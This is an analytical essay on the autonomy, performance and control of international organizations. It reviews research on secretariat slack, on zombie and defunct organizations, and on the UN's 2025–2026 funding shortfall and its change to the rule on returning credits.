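Lall thinks founders can seldom secure an organization's autonomy by writing it into the charter. No court or police force reliably stops a government from breaking the organization's internal rules, and each of the other members tends to wait for another to object. Founders also cannot foresee which issues will matter to them in twenty years, so they sometimes grant more freedom than they later want to respect. Amending a charter usually takes a large majority, so ignoring a rule is easier than changing it. Breaking the rules does some harm to a government's reputation, so Lall still expects a weak link between autonomy on paper and autonomy in practice.

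In Lall's account, two other things protect officials. One is alliances with charities, businesses and other international organizations, which can lobby governments at home, publicize interference, organize opposition to it and contribute money. Allies do this only if the partnership involves real work and they share roughly the organization's goals, and they succeed only if they are large enough to matter. The other is the difficulty of the organization's work. In the article, Lall emphasizes technical complexity. If making policy in a field takes years of specialist training, delegates struggle to draft alternatives to staff proposals or to work out who will gain and lose from them. His 2023 book extends this to any task that governments find hard to monitor.

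Guzman and Lall therefore disagree about how much a charter can determine an organization's behavior. Guzman sees drafting the charter as the members' best opportunity to control the organization. If Lall is right, members can't rely on a charter's terms, whether strict or generous, to settle how independent the organization will be.

### Testing the claim on fifty-three organizations

To test his argument, Lall measured performance using evaluations that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments published between 2008 and 2013 to decide which organizations to fund. The British and Australian ratings, for example, cover delivery of results, attention to cost, financial management and transparency. The 2017 article uses these five evaluations and covers 53 organizations. The book covers 54 institutions and adds a sixth evaluation by MOPAN, a network of 18 donor countries.

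For the article, Lall measured autonomy in practice by surveying the heads of all 53 organizations and reading their accounts. An organization could score up to one point on each of six items:

- Staff propose new policies.
- Staff draft the annual budget.
- Staff prepare the agenda of the governing bodies.
- Governing bodies decide by majority vote (half a point for a supermajority, nothing for unanimity).
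- The share of contributions that comes from sources other than governments.
- The share of income that the organization earns for itself.

He then scored the same six items from each organization's formal rules. The correlation between the two scores was 0.35, too weak in a sample of this size to rule out chance. In almost four-fifths of the organizations, the scores differed even after rounding to whole points.

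The table shows how much an organization's rating changes with one more point of autonomy, after allowing for its age, its staff numbers and whether it has field offices. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Evaluation | Organizations | Autonomy in practice | Autonomy on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 41 | 1.07* | 0.14 |
| Australian | 41 | 1.21* | 0.17 |
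| Dutch | 31 | 0.56* | −0.04 |
| Swedish | 23 | 0.69* | 0.03 |
| Danish | 17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average of all five, scaled from 0 to 1 | 53 | 0.11* | 0.02 |

In the last row, one more point of autonomy in practice is associated with a rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from roughly 0.05 to 0.17. The same step in formal autonomy makes no detectable difference. The model accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in average ratings, so most of the difference between good and bad organizations comes from other factors.

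Autonomy in practice was higher in organizations with stronger alliances and more technical work. The main results held when Lall accounted for subject area and for how unequal members were in power, and when he dropped the most unusual cases.

A correlation like this could run backwards, because governments may give more freedom to organizations that have already done well. To check, Lall used only the part of autonomy that technical complexity predicts, on the assumption that complexity affects performance only by raising autonomy. The results stayed much the same. But one of his two measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with an advanced qualification in the organization's own field. If a health agency run by doctors does better partly because doctors know medicine, the check no longer isolates the effect of autonomy. Lall also advises caution, because no statistical test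 can confirm that complexity has no direct effect on performance.

### Three food agencies in Rome

Detailed case studies can show whether autonomy came before performance, and Lall compares three organizations that look alike on paper. The FAO, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) all work on food security and are based in Rome. Nearly every government belongs to all three, and each has a board whose members serve three-year terms. In Lall's ranking of 54 institutions by donor ratings, IFAD comes 9th, the WFP 11th and the FAO 44th.

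The FAO's constitution gives its staff considerable freedom. The director-general is supposed to propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, while the governing bodies decide most things by majority vote. In practice, according to Lall, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and the governing bodies almost always wait for consensus. He traces the problem to the 1940s, when Western food exporters, led by the United States, worried that helping hungry countries would reduce their own sales. They blocked a 1946 plan for a World Food Board, which would have held a global reserve for emergencies. In 1954 they secured guidelines that prohibited food aid from displacing a country's commercial imports. After decolonization, poorer members gained influence and demanded more food aid and field programmes. From 1980 the richer members responded by delaying or withholding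 money and sometimes threatening to leave.

The exporters first captured the FAO to serve their own trade, and later, when they could no longer control it, weakened it by leaving it short of money. But Lall's idea of opportunism has the same problem as the idea of slack. He presents the quarrel of the 1960s and 1970s as a contest of national interests, yet members who wanted the FAO to do more about hunger were arguably asking it to do its job.

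The UN and the FAO set up the WFP in 1962 to deliver food aid. They also gave it generous formal powers, and its staff kept them. The staff write the plans and the budget and propose almost everything that reaches the board. During the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam over informal opposition from the United States, historically the largest donor. In most of these cases Washington let the consensus stand because it expected to lose a board vote. Statistical studies have found that WFP aid follows need more closely than it follows donors' political interests.

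Lall attributes the difference largely to allies. The WFP distributes food through about 1,250 non-governmental organizations. Between 2009 and 2011, its partners together spent 82 times as much as it did, while the FAO's partners spent only 7 times as much as the FAO, and 58 per cent of the FAO's partnerships were purely symbolic. When the United States opposed replacing shipments of American surpluses with food bought near the people who needed it, charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied it to change its position. Local and regional purchases later supplied more than 75 per cent of the WFP's food.

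Some of Lall's other comparisons are less convincing. Administration has taken about a fifth of the FAO's spending for most of its history and only 7 per cent of the WFP's, but an organization that buys and ships millions of tonnes of food will spend a smaller share on overheads than one that collects statistics and gives advice. Lall also notes that the number of undernourished people in the world has barely changed in forty years, but that number depends on far more than the FAO. Even the WFP received only 15 per cent of its contributions from sources other than governments over a decade, compared with 12 per cent at the FAO.

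IFAD helps separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of delivering food. It finances rural development, mainly through loans. Governments find this work hard to monitor, so IFAD's high rank fits Lall's theory. But IFAD would also be likely to rank high if donors simply preferred organizations with projects they can count over organizations that give advice.

### Four health organizations

Lall's book makes a similar comparison in global health. Gavi, which finances vaccination in poor countries, ranks 3rd. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria ranks 10th, UNAIDS 25th and the WHO 43rd. Gavi has helped immunize more than 820 million children in 77 countries and estimates that this has prevented 14 million deaths. Lall faults the WHO for failing to build the programmes and monitoring systems needed against the deadliest infectious diseases, and thinks the COVID-19 pandemic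 exposed these failures.

Gavi and the Global Fund are public-private partnerships, with foundations, companies and charities on their boards alongside governments. From the start, they had the kind of allies that, in Lall's theory, discourage interference. But they also have much narrower jobs than the WHO, which has to advise on almost every disease and coordinate the response to emergencies. Guzman's argument predicts that governments will tolerate more freedom in a body with a narrow job, and a narrow job is easier to do well. With four organizations, it is hard to separate the effect of the allies from that of the mandate.

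Officials shaped UNAIDS, and donors give it a middling rank and do not rate it a failure. This is also relevant to fears about officials who design new organizations.

### Governments as judges

The evaluations come from governments, which Lall considers the problem, and donors may give high marks to organizations that obey them. That bias would work against Lall's finding, because it would push autonomous organizations down the rankings. Lall reports that the five evaluations broadly agree, with an average correlation of 0.49. They agree almost as well with MOPAN's surveys, which include the views of governments and others in developing countries. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five governments used the MOPAN surveys as a source.

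A different bias is harder to dismiss. Lall's survey records whether a governing body decides by majority vote, but not whether members' votes count equally. At the World Bank, which ranks first, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which ranks sixth, the largest contributors have the most votes. An organization in which a few rich countries can outvote everyone else can therefore earn a full point for autonomy. The countries rating it are also rich donors, which would be unlikely to notice capture if they were responsible for it. Lall's test that allows for unequal power among members only partly addresses this problem, because it measures countries' general power rather than their share of the votes.

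The sample also limits how far the results generalize. More than three-quarters of the organizations in the article work in economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Good results are relatively easy to recognize in these fields, since donors can often see whether a vaccine or a food parcel arrived. None of the 54 organizations in the book inspects nuclear or chemical sites, and the nearest thing to a joint research project is CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, which ranks 29th.

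### Good performance and safety

An organization can perform well on average and still be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tightly controlled organization produces benefits worth 60 a year and an autonomous one produces 70, but the autonomous one has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 6,000. Disasters reduce its expected benefit by 12 a year, to 58, so it is the worse choice even though it looks better in almost every year. Watching 53 such organizations for three years gives 159 chances to see a disaster. The probability of seeing none is 0.998 to the power of 159, or about 73 per cent, so ratings like the ones Lall uses would probably not reflect the danger at all.

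The risk of runaway autonomy depends on which part of Lall's kind of autonomy an organization has. Majority voting counts as autonomy in his index because no single government can block a decision. But it also reduces the risk, because it makes it easier for the members together to overrule the staff. On the WFP's board, the prospect of a vote restrained the United States, and a majority could have stopped the staff if it had wanted to. Independent income and work that outsiders cannot check, however, protect officials from all the members acting together as well as from one meddling government.

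Lall addresses part of this concern in the book's chapter on whether effective institutions escape accountability, arguing that accountability mechanisms and effectiveness go together. The earlier article's results are consistent with this, since the link between autonomy and good ratings also held for indicators of transparency and of whether an organization learns from its past results. Such openness helps with the problem of hidden action because members can see sooner that something has gone wrong, but it does not give them the votes or the budget to stop it.

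## What studies of slack and of failing organizations have counted

Members must notice a problem before they can use their votes or their budget against an organization, and researchers who count failures have to notice it from further away. They rarely see the unwanted act itself, only a new audit committee, a smaller budget, or an organization that no longer gets anything done. Each of these can have several causes, so only some of the cases they count reflect runaway autonomy or weakness.

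### Why an unpunished organization is hard to interpret

Suppose that over twenty years the Locust Office's thirty members have never cut its budget, replaced its director or opened an inquiry. The staff may have followed the members' wishes so closely that there was nothing to punish. Or the members may have given up on punishment because they cannot see what the staff do or cannot agree on a penalty. Both explanations predict the same record, so we cannot tell from the record which is right. Political scientists call this problem *observational equivalence*.

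Barry Weingast and Mark Moran raised the problem in a 1983 article on the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. When Congress seldom intervenes in an agency's work, the agency may be running itself, or its officials may know that Congress can punish them and try to work out what it wants, leaving Congress no need to intervene.

Punishments are therefore a poor gauge at both extremes, since there are none when members' threat to punish is fully credible or when members have no power to punish. They are probably most common in between, where members can punish officials but have not frightened them into obedience. A rise in punishments could mean that officials are behaving worse or that members are regaining control.

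Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing what governments said they wanted with what officials then did. They can also wait for the members' wishes to change and see whether the organization follows, as an obedient one should. Liu's data on climate jobs after the 2016 American election come close to such a test, and there the organizations followed. But both methods require knowing what governments want on each issue, so larger comparisons still tend to rely on punishments.

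### Sixteen UN institutions

Heldt and colleagues counted members' reactions despite knowing about this problem, because they wanted a measure that would work across many organizations. They coded 23 management reviews by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates 28 UN entities. Sixteen institutions had at least one review in the standard format, which the Unit has used since 1999. The World Tourism Organization counts as two cases, before and after a reorganization, for a total of 17.

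For each case they looked for four reactions by the members:

- hiring an outsider to evaluate the organization
- setting up a committee to monitor it
- cutting its budget
- cutting its staff

Each reaction counted for one point, or two if the inspectors discussed it at length. Three or more points gave a slack score of 1, two gave 0.7, one gave 0.3 and none gave 0. Cases that scored above 0.5 went into the slacking group.

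Eleven of the 17 cases ended up there. Some involve recognizable misconduct. At the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates national postal services, inspectors described political appointments by the director-general and promotions of people unqualified for their new posts. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is harder to judge. Inspectors found mismanagement but also found that member states had lost interest, and that loss of interest gave the secretariat much of its leverage.

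Eleven of the 17 cases, about 65 per cent, were counted because the organization's members reacted. The score does not record whether the reaction worked, and where it did, the organization slacked without escaping control, so the figure is not a rate of runaway autonomy. A secretariat that had escaped so completely that its members no longer tried to stop it would score 0, the same as a perfectly obedient one.

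Two organizations did score 0, though their members supervise them very differently. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, governments take part in day-to-day management and help appoint professional staff. The World Food Programme leaves large decisions to its regional and country offices, and according to Lall, its staff have pushed through projects that the US government disliked. Jankauskas (2021), in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*, drew on interviews with governments and officials and found that the Programme's members trust its staff and supervise them lightly. The staff try to balance the members' competing interests.

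### Counting a budget cut as slack

Heldt and colleagues concede that members also cut budgets for reasons unrelated to slack, and that their measure misses slack that members have not punished. They hope to limit these errors by using four indicators and checking them against other documents. But the measure depends heavily on budget cuts, which appear in 11 of the 17 cases, more than any other reaction, and in nine of the 11 cases that count as slacking.

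A budget cut may be a sign that an organization has misbehaved, but it is also a fairly direct sign that the organization may lack the money to do its job. A researcher measuring weakness could use the same column of data to report that 11 of the 17 cases were weak.

The individual cases do not settle which reading is better. The cut counted at UNCTAD was a fall in voluntary contributions from 36.8 million dollars in 2007 to 30.7 million in 2010, about 17 per cent. Those years include the global financial crisis, when donors had reasons to save that were unrelated to UNCTAD. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime also gets a point for a budget cut because its unearmarked funding had fallen, although its overall budget had grown substantially. Heldt and colleagues trace much of the slack there to earmarking and to a half-finished merger of two older agencies. Member states created both problems,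 which would make the office weaker as well as harder to supervise.

The published scores make it possible to recount without the two ambiguous indicators:

| Rule for counting a case as slack | Cases out of 17 |
|---|---|
| All four indicators, at least two points (the original rule) | 11 |
| Evaluators and committees only, at least one point | 13 |
| Evaluators and committees only, at least two points | 5 |
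| Evaluators and committees only, both present | 3 |
| *For comparison:* any budget cut | 11 |

None of the alternative scoring rules is clearly right. Requiring two points is much stricter when only two indicators are left, and members may set up a committee to monitor each other rather than the staff. But a result that can move from 3 to 13 when the scoring rule changes can't support a firm claim about how common slack is.

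The World Tourism Organization shows how this could mislead a designer into thinking that a reorganization had reduced slack. Its score fell from 1 to 0.3 after the reorganization, during which its staffing rules shifted in the members' favour. The whole fall comes from a budget cut that counted double in the earlier period and was absent in the later one, and the other indicators are identical. By the same logic, the UN's present cash shortage would raise the slack scores of bodies that had done nothing wrong.

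### Who controls the staff

Heldt and colleagues focused more on when slack occurs than on how often. They tested four features of organizations using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. Two combinations cover nine of the 11 slacking cases.

In one group, the staffing rules favour the secretariat and outsiders have wide access to the organization's work. This group has seven cases, including the WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO). In the other group, which has three cases, the staffing rules also favour the secretariat, authority is spread among its departments, and the mandate is vague. UNESCO belongs to both groups. The reasoning is that outsiders bring officials information and support, while scattered authority lets the head of an organization blame a department when something goes wrong.

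Staffing rules favour the secretariat when, for example, it recruits through its own competitions or extends contracts on its own authority. They favour members when governments vet recruits or when many jobs depend on earmarked money. Ten of the 11 slacking cases had rules that favoured the secretariat. To test whether a condition is necessary, the method asks how much of the outcome the condition covers. If *s* is a case's score for staffing rules and *a* its score for slack,

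consistency = Σ min(*s*, *a*) / Σ *a* = 9.1 / 10.7 = 0.85.

The usual threshold is 0.90, so Heldt and colleagues call the condition almost necessary.

The finding partly holds up in the recount. All five cases that still have two points for evaluators and committees also have staffing rules that favour the secretariat. But 11 of the 17 cases have such rules, and five cases drawn at random would all have them about 7 per cent of the time. The recount weakens the reverse claim more, because ten of the 11 cases with such rules slacked in the original scoring and only five did in the recount.

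The FAO is the only organization whose staff rules favoured the secretariat but which did not count as slacking. Heldt and colleagues suggest this was because its mandate was precise and its staff came and went too quickly to form views of their own. In the year to June 2001 it issued 6,477 short-term contracts, almost twice the number of its regular staff. Such turnover may well keep officials obedient, but it is a poor way to run an organization that depends on expertise, and the FAO does badly in Lall's donor ratings. A founder who copied the FAO to avoid slack might end up with a weak organization.

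Heldt and colleagues treat outside access as a route to slack, while Lall treats alliances with outsiders as the main protection against government interference. The ILO doesn't fit either idea neatly, because its rules give unions and employers a share in choosing its head and setting its budget, which makes them principals rather than outsiders.

### Loose control and obedient staff

Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, measured control and the behaviour of officials separately in eight organizations to see whether they go together. They found that low control did not always come with runaway agents, nor high control with docile ones.

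Jankauskas's thesis contains an earlier version of the paper with the scores. The control index runs from 0 to 6 and is higher when, among other things, evaluators report to governments, the board meets often, votes are weighted, members have a say in senior appointments, and a large share of the money is earmarked. The behaviour index, also from 0 to 6, draws on 131 interviews with staff. It measures how actively officials seek outside allies, raise new issues, find out in advance what governments will accept, use their formal powers strategically and promote their own policies. Jankauskas and his co-authors treat a high behaviour score as a propensity to slack.

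| Organization | Control by members | Entrepreneurial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 4.87 | 5.5 |
| International Organization for Migration | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| ILO | 2.80 | 1.0 |
| FAO | 2.46 | 4.5 |
| WHO | 2.41 | 3.0 |
| UNHCR | 2.37 | 6.0 |
| UN Environment Programme | 2.25 | 5.0 |
| NATO | 2.10 | 1.5 |

If control restrained officials in a simple way, the second column would rise as the first fell. Instead, the correlation across the eight organizations is about +0.3, and it is roughly zero without the IMF. Eight organizations are too few to conclude much from either figure, but neither suggests a strong negative relationship.

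NATO is the main example of obedient staff under loose control, though this reading is open to challenge. Cortell and Peterson had earlier argued that governments designed NATO to leave its staff little room to act on their own. NATO scores zero on the control index for its voting rule, because allies who need consensus will find it hard to punish the secretariat. But the council meets at least weekly, and its consensus rule also means that the staff cannot start anything that even one ally opposes. NATO may therefore be a case of obedient staff under tight control, which would fit the standard theory.

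The IMF is a better counterexample. Its board meets several times a week, its evaluators report to that board, and management must consult members before it appoints anyone at or above the level of division chief. Even so, one official told the interviewers that staff sometimes deliberately deliver papers on major policy issues late, so that in an emergency the board has to follow management. This account comes from only one of 15 interviews, but it describes hidden action that a count of punishments would miss.

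However, loyal officials can also score high on the behaviour index, because it gives points for finding out what governments want before drafting a policy, which a loyal official would do too. Jankauskas and his co-authors accept that staff may depart from governments' political preferences while staying true to the mandate. They measure the potential for slack but do not trace its effect on outcomes.

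Three organizations appear in both this study and the one by Heldt and colleagues, and the two studies disagree about them. The FAO has the lowest slack score of the three in Heldt and colleagues' study but the highest score for entrepreneurial behaviour in this one. Heldt and colleagues count the ILO as slacking, while Jankauskas and colleagues give it as their example of an organization where slack is unlikely. The ILO's slack score comes entirely from the creation of a monitoring committee, which treats supervision as a symptom of slack, whereas the control index counts a committee that reports to members as a restraint. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the studies cover different periods.

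### Influence over particular decisions

Studies of single decisions avoid some of these problems because a researcher can trace who wanted what. Ege, Bauer and Wagner, in *Conditions of Policy Influence of International Public Administrations*, examined 17 decisions at the FAO, the WHO, the ILO and UNESCO. They distinguished an administration's *autonomy of will* (its ability to form its own preferences) from its *autonomy of action* (its ability to act on them). All four administrations could influence policy when conditions were favourable. Those with strong autonomy of will could do so even in unfavourable conditions, whereas autonomy of action made little difference.

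This fits the finding by Jankauskas and colleagues that what officials are like matters as well as what the rules permit. It also gives members less reason to rely on withholding formal powers from a secretariat, since staff with firm views may shape decisions without them. But Ege and colleagues measured influence, which is different from slack. In follow-up case studies, they found that the trust of governments and other stakeholders helped to explain this influence, which suggests that members often welcomed the advice. They also chose the 17 decisions for comparison, so the results cannot show how often officials prevail across all decisions.

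Two older bodies of work concern organizations with far more power and money. Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney's 2003 article on environmental reform at the World Bank covers lending that did not match what important member governments wanted and how those governments brought the Bank closer to their wishes. Jankauskas describes it as a detailed account of members' control, though specific to one case. The Bank could depart from its members' preferences for a time, but not indefinitely once enough of them agreed on what to change.

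Mark Pollack's work on the European Commission, including a 1997 article on delegation in the European Community, treats the Commission's independence as varying with the issue and with the controls governments have set up. The Commission is the most likely place to find a secretariat that has escaped its members' control, because it has real legal powers and the sole right to make many proposals. Even there, later studies of trade talks, cited by Heldt and colleagues, found that governments leave the Commission more room for slack when they give it a vaguer negotiating mandate, so they can narrow that room by writing a precise one.

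These cases are poor evidence of how often slack occurs because researchers picked them for their interest. *Regaining control of errant agents?* has the same limitation, since it starts from two organizations where slack had already occurred. The cases can show that slack in strong organizations has often been partial and reversible, but they can't rule out exceptions.

### Dead organizations and zombies

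Researchers have also counted organizations that stopped working or stopped existing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organizations from 1950 onwards and classified about 52 per cent as alive and functioning, about 10 per cent as essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent as *zombies*, which continue to operate without making progress towards their mandates. Roughly two in five of those that still existed were zombies.

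Gray links an organization's vitality to the quality of its secretariat. Organizations with similar goals and overlapping memberships compete for the same people, and those that can attract talented staff and let them make policy with some autonomy are more likely to stay active. Lall reached a similar finding with a different measure and a different set of organizations. The causation could run the other way, because talented people have good reason to leave a declining organization.

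Gray's category of zombie organizations has the same ambiguity as Heldt and colleagues' budget cuts. An organization may make no progress because its members give it too little money or authority, which is weakness, or because its officials collect their salaries and do very little, which is shirking. Gray's result about staff quality is compatible with both. A zombie organization would count as a case of runaway autonomy only if its members had tried together to revive or close it and failed. It seems more likely that in most cases nobody cared enough to try.

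In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record to distinguish life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. This makes it easier to tell a temporary slump from a real decline. The comparison is less suited to spotting a runaway organization, which might be very busy. If the Locust Office's director sent the planes to monitor farmers instead of locusts, the Office would keep up its flights and meetings and could look healthy.

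Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2015, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. An older dataset that ends in 2005 records 178 deaths among 528 organizations, or 34 per cent. Both counts contradict many scholars' assumption that international organizations almost never die, which would support the fear of creating one that its founders cannot get rid of.

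Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure is much higher than Gray's 10 per cent partly because Gray looked only at economic organizations since 1950, while her list goes back to the Congress of Vienna and covers both world wars. Her figure is also a share of all organizations ever created, not a yearly risk. If the 561 organizations had existed for an average of 35 years (an invented figure), 218 deaths would be about 1.1 per cent a year, or roughly 11 per cent over a decade.

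The end of an organization is also an uncertain sign that it was weak. Some of the organizations were formally dissolved, some ended when their founding treaties expired, and some ended because their members went to war with each other. The European Coal and Steel Community ended in 2002 when its fifty-year treaty expired and the European Union took over its work, which few people would call a failure. The League of Nations, which closed in 1946 after failing to prevent a world war, is a much better example of weakness.

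The death count shows that governments can and do let international organizations die, which weakens the claim that they are nearly impossible to get rid of. It does not show that governments can close any organization they like, because one that had escaped their control would be among the survivors.

Evidence on organizations that decline without ceasing to exist is thinner. Debre and Dijkstra (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, noted that scholars had studied how organizations are founded, designed and replaced but had not systematically established whether they were declining. So there is no long series of data on weak organizations to compare with the counts of slack. The available figures also come from different populations, so a ratio of Gray's 38 per cent to Heldt and colleagues' 65 per cent would be meaningless.

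The table sets out what each dataset can contribute to a comparison.

| Source | What the researchers counted | What it can say about frequency | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heldt and colleagues | Members' reactions in 17 cases at 16 UN institutions | Members often tighten supervision or cut budgets (11 cases passed the threshold) | Whether slack caused the cuts, or whether any secretariat escaped |
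| Jankauskas and colleagues | Control and staff behaviour in eight organizations | Loose control and assertive staff do not reliably go together | How often assertive staff act against the members |
| Ege and colleagues | Influence on 17 selected decisions in four organizations | Officials can shape decisions in all four | How often they do so, or whether members objected |
| Gray | Vitality of economic organizations since 1950 | Nearly 38 per cent make no progress and about 10 per cent are essentially dead | Whether members or idle staff are to blame |
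| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Deaths among 561 organizations, 1815–2015 | 39 per cent have ceased to exist | How many died of weakness, or how many survivors are weak |

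## Money as a cause of weakness and a means of control

None of these counts can distinguish organizations that stall because their members underfund them from those that stall because their staff stop trying. The United Nations is easier to examine because it publishes what each member owes and has paid. Its regular budget funds the secretariat in New York and work on human rights, development and conflict prevention. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, as do agencies such as the WHO.

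The UN's members vote a budget every year, but they can't make the largest contributor pay its share. Members therefore can't always cure an organization's weakness by voting more money, though people who fear runaway autonomy tend to think they can.

### How the UN ran short

After the General Assembly approves a budget, the secretariat calculates what each of the 193 members must pay. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, more than any other country. NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026) reports that in 2025 members paid only 76.7 per cent of that year's dues, and that the year ended with record arrears of 1.57 billion dollars. Those arrears equalled nearly 45 per cent of a year's dues, compared with about 15 per cent a decade earlier.

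Collections in early 2026 were slightly better. By 30 April the UN had received 1.67 billion dollars, or 51.4 per cent of the 3.3 billion it had asked for, and 106 members had paid in full, the most by that date in two decades. Members still owed 2.8 billion dollars, including debts from earlier years, and the United States owed 2.04 billion of it. Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, told the Assembly's budget committee that the UN had enough cash to meet its legal obligations only until mid-August. Her figures are in the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

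An organization with savings can survive a bad year, but the UN had used up its savings. By October 2025 it had borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund, which exists to cover cash shortfalls (United Nations, 2025).

The shortage shrank the organization and took away managers' choice of where to cut. Secretary-General António Guterres told the budget committee that posts were vacant because people had left and the UN could not afford to replace them. "Vacancies do not correspond to a strategic priority," he said, as Mishra (2025) reports in *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*. The Assembly then approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

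Peacekeeping suffered in the same way, and some of the cost fell on countries that had paid their dues. The UN reimburses governments that lend it troops and equipment. By May 2026 it owed these governments, many of them in developing countries, roughly 483 million dollars for equipment. The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026) reports that the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, complained that its members were in effect financing the missions.

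### Returning money that never arrived

An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to return the difference to members as credits against their future dues. The rule applied even when the UN had underspent because members had not paid.

Suppose the Locust Office has a budget of 100 million dollars and no savings. Its largest member owes 22 million and never pays. The other twenty-nine owe 78 million between them and always pay what the Office asks. In the first year the Office receives 78 million and spends all of it, which is 22 million below budget. Under the old rule it must credit that 22 million to the members in proportion to their dues. The large member gets 4.84 million off its debt, and the others get 17.16 million off their next bill. In the second year the Office therefore receives

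78 − 17.16 = 60.84 million dollars.

The gap between budget and spending is now 39.16 million, so the credits are larger still. Each year the cash is 0.78 times the cash of the year before:

| Year | Cash under the old rule (millions) | Cash if the Office returns no credits (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 78.0 |

By the fourth year, the Office has lost 63 per cent of its budget because one member refuses to pay its 22 per cent share, although every other member has paid its bills.

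The UN declined by the same mechanism, but more slowly, because the United States paid something, credits took time to reach members, and the Assembly cut the budget itself. In October 2025 Guterres expected to return 300 million dollars at the start of 2026 and feared having to return 600 million in 2027, which he called a "race to bankruptcy" (Mishra, 2025, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*). By the following summer the estimate for January 2027 was 420 million dollars, about 13 per cent of the regular budget, with another 900 million due from peacekeeping that July. Both figures come from the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan (Xinhua, 2026, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*).

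On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed its rule on returning unspent funds for a trial period of four years, without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds* (2026). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), separates unspent money that members had paid in from unspent money that they still owed. The UN still returns the first kind automatically. It records the second kind as credits in special accounts. Ramanathan explained that the UN will pay these credits only when the missing dues come in, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026).

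The change would keep the Locust Office's cash at 78 million a year, which would stop the spiral but leave the original gap of 22 million.

The new rule also does little about members that pay in the final months of the year, as many governments do. Suppose every member pays, but one pays its 12 million on 30 December. An Office without savings will have spent only 88 million by then, and may have left planes on the ground during a June swarm. The Office then has to return the last 12 million because it is unspent and backed by cash. The members will have paid in full for a service they did not get.

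The episode is a fair test of how easily members can cure weakness. They could change a rule they jointly controlled, but they had postponed the question at an earlier session and acted only when the money was about to run out. They did nothing about the unpaid dues, because no Assembly vote can collect them.

### September and after

The UN got past the middle of August by holding back spending. China then paid its full regular dues for the year, 641.4 million dollars, on 1 September. The United States paid 725 million on 15 September, a few days after sending 102 million for peacekeeping. According to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN*, the United States still owed 1.312 billion dollars to the regular budget.

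The American payment came a week before President Donald Trump was due to address the Assembly, and it protected the country's vote there. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears exceed two years' dues loses its vote in the Assembly. Without further payments, the United States would probably have lost its vote in January, according to the former UN official Eugene Chen, cited in KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. Washington did not explain its reasons, but if keeping its vote was one of them, Article 19 in effect sets a minimum on what members pay. That minimum is low, because a government can stay more than a year behind indefinitely and still vote.

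Unpaid regular dues stood at 1.46 billion dollars by mid-October, down from 1.87 billion a year earlier, according to India's delegate in PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States owed about nine-tenths of the outstanding amount. Guterres had just proposed a 2027 budget of 3.3 billion dollars, 1.2 per cent below the approved level for 2026, and told governments that efficiency could not make up for "an unstable financial foundation", according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). The Assembly usually settles the budget in the last days of December. Even an approved budget only sets a limit on spending, which the UN can reach only if members pay. The White House's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year contained nothing for the UN's regular budget or peacekeeping, according to The Global Observatory's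 *Reforming the UN Won’t Get the US to Pay* (2026).

### Withholding dues

Some American non-payment was deliberate pressure. In the narrow form of this pressure, a government subtracts from its dues its share of the spending it dislikes. The United States had held back about 153.4 million dollars in what it calls policy-based withholdings, including 10.6 million meant for the UN Human Rights Council. Such withholding is imprecise because dues go into a common pool. The secretariat is left 10.6 million short and has to decide which work to cut, so the Council does not automatically lose that amount.

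In the broad form of this control, a government withholds much larger sums until the organization changes. In April 2026 American diplomats circulated two notes that made a significant part of the year's dues depend on nine reforms. Exame's *EUA reabrem cofres para a ONU, mas cobram reformas* (2026) lists several, including a less generous pension scheme, an end to business-class travel for many staff, fewer senior posts, and a 10 per cent cut to peacekeeping missions that Washington considered ineffective. The United States also wanted the Secretary-General to stop accepting funds with a single donor, a demand aimed at a fund China set up in 2016 with 200 million dollars.

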